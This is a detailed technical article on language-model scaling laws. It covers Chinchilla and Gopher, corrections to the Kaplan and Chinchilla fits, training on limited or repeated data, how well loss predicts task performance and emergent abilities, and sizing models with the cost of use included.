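Chinchilla has the same 80 layers as Gopher but half the width, which gives it a quarter of the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues ran both models on largely the same tests, with these accuracies in percent:

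| Benchmark | What it tests | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied language and reasoning tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h | Reading, from English exams | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions | General knowledge | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular misconceptions | 43.7 | 66.7 |
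| HellaSwag | Likeliest next event | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 81.8 | 81.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU score as 67.5%. Both figures are above the 63.4% that 73 forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year after the paper appeared. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which has more than seven times as many parameters, on all but one of the common-sense tests the team ran.

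Some of this gain probably came from other changes. The team trained Chinchilla with a newer optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), kept a higher-precision copy of the parameters during training, and slightly changed the mixture of text. In a side experiment with a 680-million-parameter model, these training changes alone lowered the loss. Chinchilla was also trained on far more text, so more of the test passages may have been in its training data. The team therefore put less weight on its text-prediction results than on tests such as MMLU. They acknowledged that Chinchilla and Gopher were their only two comparable large-scale runs.

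A smaller experiment removed most of these doubts. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gave an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method gave 2.86 billion. The team trained models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters with the same proportions and settings, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

Chinchilla also takes much less compute and memory to run than Gopher. By the 2N rule, it uses 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, against 5.6 × 10¹¹ for Gopher. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 140 gigabytes instead of 560, so its parameters fit on two 80-gigabyte GPUs, while Gopher's need seven. Chinchilla could be both better and cheaper to run because Gopher was so far from the best split of training compute between parameters and text.

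### Why Kaplan's rule was different

Hoffmann and colleagues offered two explanations. The first was the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run to reduce the final loss. Kaplan's team used a single schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and took the losses of shorter runs from partway through it, before the learning rate had come down. Those losses were too high, which made training on less text look worse than it is. The second was that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters. The best model size does not follow a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic chart, so projections from small models can be misleading.

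Two studies in 2024 tested these ideas and found that the schedule mattered little. Porian and colleagues analyzed over 900 training runs, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They began with Kaplan's settings and got an exponent of 0.86 for the best number of parameters, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team had measured before correcting for batch size. (The better-known 0.73 is the corrected figure.) Then they fixed one setting after another. These are the results on a dataset that resembles Kaplan's:

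| Change | Exponent for parameters | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.86 | 5 to 2,617 |
| Count the output layer's computation | 0.70 | 8 to 262 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 55 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 7 to 42 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.52 | 11 to 22 |

The output layer turns the model's last list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's team left this layer's parameters out of their estimates of computation, which made the estimates about 10% too low for the larger models in the study and about 90% too low for the smallest. Small models therefore seemed smaller and appeared to need less computation than they did, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with the compute budget than it really does.

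Warmup is the start of a training run, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's team fixed it at 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. Many small models would have reached their best stopping point before then, so they needed extra text to finish the warmup. Porian's group instead set the warmup to one token per parameter. Kaplan's large fixed batch caused a similar problem, because the best runs for small models had only a few hundred updates.

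The criticism of the learning-rate schedule was accurate, since the rate had fallen by less than 1.5% in Kaplan's best short runs. But correcting it moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the exponent in the last row of the table is 0.52 with a constant learning rate. Decay lowers the loss but doesn't change the best split much.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by calculation. They started with Chinchilla's formula, which counts every parameter, and calculated the effect of leaving out the embedding, the table that turns tokens into numbers, as Kaplan's team did. In a model with about 10 million other parameters, the embedding makes up half of the total. Simulated models in Kaplan's size range gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the exponent in Chinchilla's formula is about 0.5. They then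 trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when counting every parameter and 0.74 when leaving out the embedding.

Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap between the exponents to the difference in counting, while in Porian's experiments it accounts for about half. They may disagree partly because they were explaining different exponents, 0.73 and 0.88. In a large model, the embedding and output layers are a tiny share of the total, so the two ways of counting nearly agree and Chinchilla's exponent applies.

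### Errors in Chinchilla's formula

The rule that size and text should grow together has held up since 2022, but the constants in the published formula have not. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered 245 of DeepMind's runs from a chart in the paper by reading the position and color of each dot from the image file. They left out five outliers and fitted the formula again:

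| Constant | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for parameters | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which put them on the wrong scale for its stopping rule. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed the mistake. The mistake also explains why the paper gave an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Separately, the DeepMind paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a typical run of 100 billion tokens.

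The refit agrees with the training-curve and equal-computation methods. For Gopher's computing budget, the faulty fit had put the best size at 40 billion parameters, while the other methods had put it as high as 70 billion. The DeepMind team chose 70 billion, partly for practical reasons, so the error did not affect Chinchilla.

The refitted constants also show how much a wrong choice of size costs. For Gopher's budget, they predict these losses:

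| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.34 trillion | 0.050 | 0.126 | 1.993 |
| 140 billion | 0.69 trillion | 0.064 | 0.098 | 1.979 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.076 | 1.974 |
| 35 billion | 2.7 trillion | 0.104 | 0.059 | 1.980 |
| 17.5 billion | 5.5 trillion | 0.132 | 0.046 | 1.995 |

For the same training compute, a model half or twice the best size has a loss only about 0.005 higher. A model with 17.5 billion parameters would end up with about the same loss as one with 280 billion and would need a sixteenth of the arithmetic per token, if the developer had 5.5 trillion tokens to train it on. Developers later took advantage of this by training small models well past the compute-optimal point.

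The formula is much less reliable for predicting how far the loss can fall. The refit moved the floor by 0.12, while the loss at Gopher's budget is only about 0.16 above the floor. The prediction depends even more on whether the formula has a floor at all. Kaplan's power law, which has none, predicts that ten times Gopher's computation would lower the loss by about 0.19, while the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts about 0.05.

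Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the parameter counts DeepMind reported did not match its models' listed dimensions. A standard formula gave a different count for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and by up to 15.2%. They refitted the scaling law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

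They then distorted the parameter counts to see which errors would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant across budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count, or exaggerating the differences between small and large models, made the ratio rise or fall with the budget. Leaving out the embedding is roughly like subtracting a fixed number, because it removes a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

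The equal-computation method, which leading developers use widely, also has a flaw. It fits a parabola to a valley that is not a true parabola. If α and β are equal, the valley is symmetric and the fitted parabola's lowest point still lands on the best size. Otherwise one side is steeper, and the parabola's lowest point slightly misses the best size. It misses by the same percentage at every budget, so the ratio is wrong but the exponents are unaffected. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that with Chinchilla's own exponents, the error is about 4% if the tested sizes run from a sixteenth to 16 times the best one.

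The error can be larger in real experiments. Czech and colleagues read the data points from Meta's chart for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. At that budget, the parabola method's estimate of the best amount of text was about 60% higher than the estimate from a direct fit of the formula. Most of the difference came from valleys that were too shallow to locate a minimum or whose tested sizes lay mostly on one side of it. The estimated waste was 6.5% of the computation, or about $1.4 million. This is small relative to the error in the amount of text, which is consistent with the valley being flat.

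The formula also goes wrong when size and text are far out of balance, because it leaves out the interaction between them. Videau and colleagues restored the interaction by raising the sum of the two terms to a power:

loss = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is Chinchilla's formula. They fitted both versions to their own runs, then tested them on three models that were larger and trained on more text than any in the fit. The average error was 5.2% for Chinchilla's formula and 0.7% for theirs. At the scale of today's largest training runs, the best ratios the two formulas predict can differ by a factor of 100. The top and bottom rows of the table for Gopher's budget are therefore the least certain.

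Measured ratios vary less than that. Porian's tuned models did best with 14 to 16 tokens per parameter on web text, at budgets below 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) found a best ratio of about 25 with a newer optimizer. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research by DeepSeek in which cleaner text lowered the best ratio. Twenty is a reasonable starting point, but developers who want an exact figure have to measure it for their own dataset and training recipe.

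### When there is not enough text

At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 20 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla's formula assumes that none of this text is repeated. Chinchilla's own training already repeated some sources, going through Wikipedia 3.4 times and the web pages that made up 45% of its text 1.24 times.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed the first widely used correction for repeated text in 2023. They replaced D in Chinchilla's formula with a smaller "effective" number of tokens, in which each further pass over the same text counts for less than the last. In their experiments, training on the same text up to about four times worked nearly as well as training on new text. In their formula, extra passes can stop helping but never do harm, although in practice a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it and does worse on new text.

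Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, modeled that harm directly. They trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters, on up to 16 passes over 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens. The simplest version of their formula adds one term to Chinchilla's:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes, D = RU the total, and P a constant that depends on the training recipe. The penalty grows with each extra pass and with the size of the model relative to its text. Lovelace's group then trained the models that each formula recommended for the same budget, in one case with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

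| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| With a penalty for repetition | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The best row comes from a more flexible version of the penalty, with four fitted constants. Perplexity fell by 13% from the first row to the last, with the same computation and text. Here the larger model is the better use of the budget, whereas Chinchilla's rule usually favors a smaller one. Stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, reduced the penalty by about 70% but made models trained on their text only once slightly worse.

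Muennighoff's group had given the opposite advice, to train smaller models for more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in Chinchilla's formula. Muennighoff's group had taken its constants from DeepMind's runs, which used a different preparation of the same web text. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the group's own single-pass models. Refitting them raised this to 99% and brought the two analyses into agreement.

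Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition without relying on a fitted formula. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters and compared each repeated run with one on the same amount of entirely new text. A token in its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half that of new ones after about

2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

passes, which is four to five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. When the amount of text is fixed, larger models tolerate less repetition. With 1 billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

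Chai and Xiong also found that a fixed supply of text limits the useful size of a model. With 500 million distinct tokens, the lowest predicted loss was at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the text. Any further computation raised the loss, however it was divided between parameters and passes. Lovelace's best model for the same amount of text was 13 times larger. The two groups used different optimizers and datasets, and they also searched different ranges of tokens per parameter. Lovelace's model was trained on 0.7 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, while Chai and Xiong did not search below 5.

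## Does lower loss mean better performance on tasks? (2022–2025)

The formulas of Kaplan, Hoffmann and their successors predict loss, but customers pay for performance on tasks, so the case for larger models also depends on whether lower loss improves that performance. The GPT-3 results were mixed. Performance improved steadily with model size on average, but on some tasks the gains were sudden or negligible. If task scores follow loss smoothly, developers can use small experiments to forecast what a large model will be able to do, but if abilities appear without warning, they can forecast only its loss and have to build the model to find out what it is good for.

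Research since 2022 suggests that loss predicts the average score over many tasks well when the models were trained in similar ways on similar text. It predicts the score on any single task much less well, and it doesn't reflect most of the changes developers make to a model after pretraining.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abrupt improvements in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On a chart of task score against training computation, the score stays at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. For each of these examples, the table gives the smallest model in the family that had the ability:

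| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on MMLU's exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving more math word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Beating chance on questions about popular misconceptions | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
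| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row is the test on which GPT-3 had scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text only from left to right, and proposed trying a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM also reads only from left to right, but its score jumped between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. Size alone had fixed what seemed to be a design flaw, which encouraged people who wanted to keep scaling.

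The sizes in the table are not fixed thresholds. Wei's group found 14 tasks in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to chance but the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better. They suggested that PaLM's cleaner training text and its way of splitting numbers into digits might explain this.

Wei's group also looked at loss on six of the BIG-bench tasks where scores jumped suddenly. Loss on the correct answers fell steadily as models grew, even among small models whose scores had not improved. The group recognized that a strict scoring rule can hide gradual progress, but did not think this was the whole explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where a model picks one answer from a short list.

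### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring explains most of the jumps. Take a sum whose answer has ten digits, and a model that gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Correct digits out of ten, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
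|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three correct digits but lifts the score for whole answers only from about zero to 11%. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds one and a half digits but lifts the score to 60%. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the model had suddenly learned to add.

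Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so p, the chance of getting one token right, is roughly e^(−loss). An answer of L tokens is then entirely right with probability e^(−L × loss). If the loss falls as a smooth power law of model size, this probability stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises quickly, and the rise comes at larger sizes for longer answers. Schaeffer and his coauthors acknowledged that the digits of a sum are not really independent, but the curves from this simple model looked much like the published jumps.

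The number of test questions also matters. A model that gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and readers will think it has no ability.

The group tested the explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then sold access to, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The abrupt jump appeared under exact-match scoring. When the group scored the same outputs by how many tokens would need to change to correct them, performance improved gradually with size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact-match scoring.

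*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* used the published BIG-bench results because most of the models could not be queried directly. Two of the benchmark's 39 preferred scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed jumps in performance. One is exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer one point if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and nothing otherwise. Under that rule, a model that raises the probability of the right option from 5% to 30% gains nothing if it still gives 35% to a wrong one. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when its answers were rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The rescoring is stronger evidence than the 92% figure, since the two rules are also among the most common ways to mark a test.

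### Jumps that remain under other scores

Partial credit makes progress easier to predict, but a bookkeeper can't use a total with one wrong digit out of ten. Many users care most about the all-or-nothing score, on which a larger model can go from useless to useful in a single step in size. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that bigger models do perform better, but he objected to the idea that they gain something beyond the sum of their gradual improvements. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully refuted the idea of emergence.

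Some jumps in performance also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models saved at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. Whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the Brier score, performance stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain level, then improved.

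"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" defined an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. If the threshold is a level of loss rather than a size, a smaller model that reaches the same loss, for example by training on more text, should gain the ability too. Wei's group had plotted MMLU scores against perplexity as well as size, but for Gopher and Chinchilla the two plots looked alike because perplexity and training computation moved together.

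Size can still limit performance in some cases. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial lookup task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had similarly guessed that a long chain of reasoning might need a number of layers at least proportional to its number of steps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes under continuous measurements. Nobody has shown how many of the jumps in large models come from limits like these. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

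### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) presents two predictions that the company made from much smaller models. One was for GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own program code, which the company had kept out of the training text. It fitted a power law with a floor, loss = aC^b + c, where C is training computation, to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main training run started, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted value.

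The other prediction was for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the pass rates roughly followed

−(average of log pass rate over the problems) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. The logarithm does the same job here as in the ten-digit example. A pass rate of p¹⁰ jumps, but −log(p¹⁰) is just ten times the loss, which falls smoothly. With invented constants that halve the left-hand side for every tenfold increase in computation, the forecast would look like this:

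| Training computation, relative to the largest model | Negative average log pass rate | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 1/100 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 1/10 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 78% |

The typical pass rate is a geometric average, so one very hard problem lowers it a lot. A model that passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an ordinary average of 50% and a geometric average of 30%.

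OpenAI fitted the curve to models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and registered its forecasts before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. OpenAI's report charts only the third-easiest group, plotting the average log pass rate against computation relative to GPT-4. GPT-4 fell almost exactly on the curve. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. A 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later converted the curve for the third-easiest group into dollars.

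The method works only for problems that every model in the fit can solve at least once, given enough attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It therefore cannot forecast when a model will first solve something that all smaller models fail, as happens with emergent abilities. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy on this test had fallen as OpenAI's earlier models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, so outsiders could not repeat the fit.

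### Forecasting an average over many tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment openly in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. Most of the models were well past the compute-optimal ratio of about 20.

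They chained two formulas together. The first is Chinchilla's, with equal exponents for size and text, rewritten in terms of training computation C and the number of tokens per parameter M:

loss = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Changing M moves the whole curve up or down but leaves the exponent η alone, so overtrained models improve with computation at the same rate as compute-optimal ones. The second formula turns loss into the average error rate on a set of tasks:

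error = ε − k × e^(−γ × loss)

Here ε, k and γ are constants that Gadre's group fitted to data. If ε and k are 1 and γ is 10, the error is 1 − p¹⁰, as in the ten-digit example.

The loss formula worked very well. From small runs that together took a 300th of the computation, it predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7%. For tasks, the group chose 17 tests and forecast the results of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from runs with a 20th of its computation. These are the errors in the forecasts, as a percentage of the true error rate:

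| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | OpenBook QA (science questions) | HellaSwag (likeliest next event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 |
| RedPajama | 0.05 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9 | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 |

A relative error of 80% is too large for a forecast to be useful. If the model got 20% of the questions wrong, the forecast would have been 4% or 36%. The forecast of the average across tasks is much more accurate because the errors on single tasks go in both directions and partly cancel.

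The near-perfect figure for RedPajama is probably partly luck. When the group left its largest fitting run, a 1.4-billion-parameter model, out of the calculation, the error in the average rose from 0.05% to 10.6%. Forecasting task scores needed about ten times as much computation as forecasting loss. The choice of tasks also helped, because the group kept only those on which a 154-million-parameter model had already beaten chance by at least 10 points. This ruled out MMLU and similar tests, although the group reports that including them did not overturn the result. The loss formula's forecasts were often far off for models trained on English text and tested on program code.

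### Laws fitted to models from many developers

A single developer rarely trains more than about five sizes of a model, and with only five points a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by collecting the benchmark scores of 77 openly available models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama 2 with its three sizes. They then looked for a few combined scores that would account for the differences among the models. Three combined scores explained about 97% of the variation, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained almost 80% alone. The second mostly reflected mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

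Within each family, the combined scores rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of computation, but once a model's mix of abilities was known, its family did not help predict its performance on a new task. The group fitted an S-shaped curve from the combined scores to each task, using 47 models trained with no more computation than Llama 2 7B, and then tested the curves on 30 larger models.

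They applied this to four tasks that Wei's group had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On all four, the many models plotted lay along a smooth curve. Results from models that scored only slightly above chance were often enough to forecast where scores would start to rise steeply. Forecasts based on training computation alone were much worse. For the arithmetic tasks, the group lowered the computation cutoff to a quarter of its original value because many of the smaller models were already close to perfect.

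Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and promised to test them on future models. By September 1 they had tested them on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the curves for the four tasks still fit. The researchers also predicted GPT-4's results on two tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, using models that scored at least 10% lower. Programming skill had the largest weight in both predictions.

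These forecasts start from a model's scores on standard tests, so they only work for models that have already been trained. A buyer can use them to estimate how a new model will do on a related task. Deciding whether to build a model ten times larger requires predicting performance from training computation instead, and that relationship differs between model families.

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, took on the developer's problem. They used 30 families and 12 benchmarks, and tried to predict the scores of a family's larger models after seeing only its smallest. Their formula for each skill is

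skill = family constant + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ log N × log D

The constant accounts for everything specific to a model family, such as the quality of its training text, and all families share the three β values. Unlike the earlier laws, this one allows model size and the amount of training text to affect task performance separately. Its errors were similar to or lower than those of simpler formulas that used only training computation.

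The fit identified three skills, which the group named reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size and only slightly on the amount of training text, while knowledge depended heavily on both. If that is right, a small model trained on a lot of text would catch up with a larger one on facts sooner than on mathematics. The group also calculated the best way to divide a fixed amount of training compute between model size and training text for each skill. For instruction following with 10²¹ FLOP, the best split was 160 million parameters and about a trillion tokens, whereas Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter would give 2.9 billion parameters and 58 billion tokens.

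The data are too thin to support such a startling difference with much confidence. As Wei's group noted, many developers train every size in a family on the same amount of text, so these families provide little information about how more text would affect a model of fixed size. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that their most accurate version may not extrapolate to models unlike those in the fit, and it usually needs at least one model from the family in question. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise argues that a single power law cannot describe many families and many benchmarks at once.

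### When loss falls and the task score does not

But even on the same task, a lower loss can come with worse results. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained 3-billion-parameter models, each on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or in a mixture of two languages. At intervals, they fine-tuned a copy (trained it further) on example translations, then measured its loss on translations and its BLEU score, which is based on how many short runs of words match a human translation.

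When the pretraining text was half English and half the target language, both measures improved steadily. The BLEU score followed a formula that grows more slowly than a power law:

BLEU = (log(A × D^α))^β

D is the amount of pretraining text, and A, α and β are fitted constants. Fitting them to the first four measurements was enough to predict the rest well.

When a model was pretrained only on English, its BLEU score for English-to-French translation fluctuated and sometimes fell after a certain amount of pretraining text, while its loss on the same task kept falling along a power law. Anyone who looked only at the loss would have kept adding English text without improving the BLEU score. Pretraining only on German or only on Romanian led to the same mismatch between loss and BLEU, but pretraining only on French did not. Isik's group thought this was because the model has to write French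 but only read English. Translation into German did not have this problem with any of the pretraining languages, so a poor match between pretraining text and task does not always cause it.

Isik and colleagues also varied the number of example translations. With the full set (3 billion tokens for German and 21 billion for French), pretraining made little or no difference. They held model size fixed in each experiment, so their findings concern the amount and kind of text rather than the number of parameters.

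Even models trained on the same text can have nearly equal losses but different task scores. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, trained 63 models of different sizes and shapes and found that loss was a poor guide to accuracy on tests of everyday physical tasks, yes/no questions and likely next events. They used their scaling law only to shortlist designs, then trained the shortlisted models and compared their task scores. This takes more compute than relying on loss alone, but it is sensible when the candidates have similar losses.

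The widest gap between loss and usefulness comes from post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses, or reward it for responses that people rate highly. Gadre's group left this stage out of their experiments. Wei's group describes how post-training with human feedback led human raters to prefer an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters over much larger models, a ranking that no scaling law for pretraining loss would have predicted.

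The effect of post-training depends on the skill. In the fits by Maia Polo's group, post-training improved instruction following in every family they plotted, and by much more than differences in model size or training text did. Its effect on reasoning varied across families, and they found no strong effect on knowledge. Similarly, OpenAI found that the version of GPT-4 trained with human feedback did no better on average on multiple-choice exam questions than the version without it.

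The gains from prompting techniques are more predictable. A model can write out intermediate steps before answering, or produce several such answers and choose the most common one. Ruan's group forecast the gains from both on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using models no larger than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Writing out the steps helped stronger models much more than weaker ones. The gain from choosing the most common of five answers depended much less on the model's strength, and it meant paying for five times as much output.

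## Choosing a model's size with the cost of use included (2023–2024)

Chinchilla's formula gives the model with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training computation, but it leaves out the computation needed to run the model after training. From 2023, researchers and developers instead fixed a target loss and looked for the model that reached it with the least total computation for training and use. That model is smaller than the one Chinchilla's formula gives for that loss, and it needs more training text.

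### Minimizing lifetime computation

Let Q be the number of tokens a model will process for its users, prompts and replies together. Training takes about 6N FLOP per token and use about 2N, so

lifetime computation = 6ND + 2NQ

The developer wants the smallest total that still reaches a chosen loss ℓ:

E + A / N^α + B / D^β = ℓ

Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger. Both parts of the total are proportional to N, so the total rises by 1%. But the larger model has a lower loss, and the developer can cut the training text until the loss is back at ℓ. The extra parameters lower the loss by 1% of αA / N^α, and each 1% cut in text raises it by 1% of βB / D^β. The text can therefore shrink by (αA / N^α) / (βB / D^β) percent. This saves only training computation, which is a share 1 / (1 + Q / 3D) of the total. At the best size the saving just cancels the 1% rise, which gives

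αA / N^α = βB / D^β × (1 + Q / 3D)

When Q = 0, this is Chinchilla's condition. When Q reaches 3D, running the model takes as much computation as training it, and the factor in brackets is 2. As Q grows further, meeting the condition requires fewer parameters and more training text.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, proved that no general formula gives the best N and D once Q is above zero. Putting the condition into the loss formula does leave an equation with D as its only unknown:

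ℓ − E = B / D^β × [1 + (β / α) × (1 + Q / 3D)]

A computer can solve this numerically, and N then follows from the loss formula. The group, at the software company Databricks, used Chinchilla's published constants with slightly more precise exponents (α = 0.336 and β = 0.283). For the loss that a 13-billion-parameter model reaches under Chinchilla's rule, about 2.05, the equation gives:

| Tokens processed for users | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation saved, compared with 13 billion parameters |
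|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 billion | 0.58 trillion | 44 | |
| 1 trillion | 8.3 billion | 0.97 trillion | 116 | 8.5% |
| 2 trillion | 7.0 billion | 1.25 trillion | 180 | 17% |
| 10 trillion | 4.5 billion | 2.7 trillion | 600 | 46% |

The third row is the main example in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. Training the 7-billion-parameter model takes 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 4.5 × 10²² for the larger model. Processing 2 trillion tokens takes 2.8 × 10²² FLOP with the smaller model and 5.2 × 10²² with the larger one, so the smaller model uses 1.7 × 10²² fewer FLOP in total.

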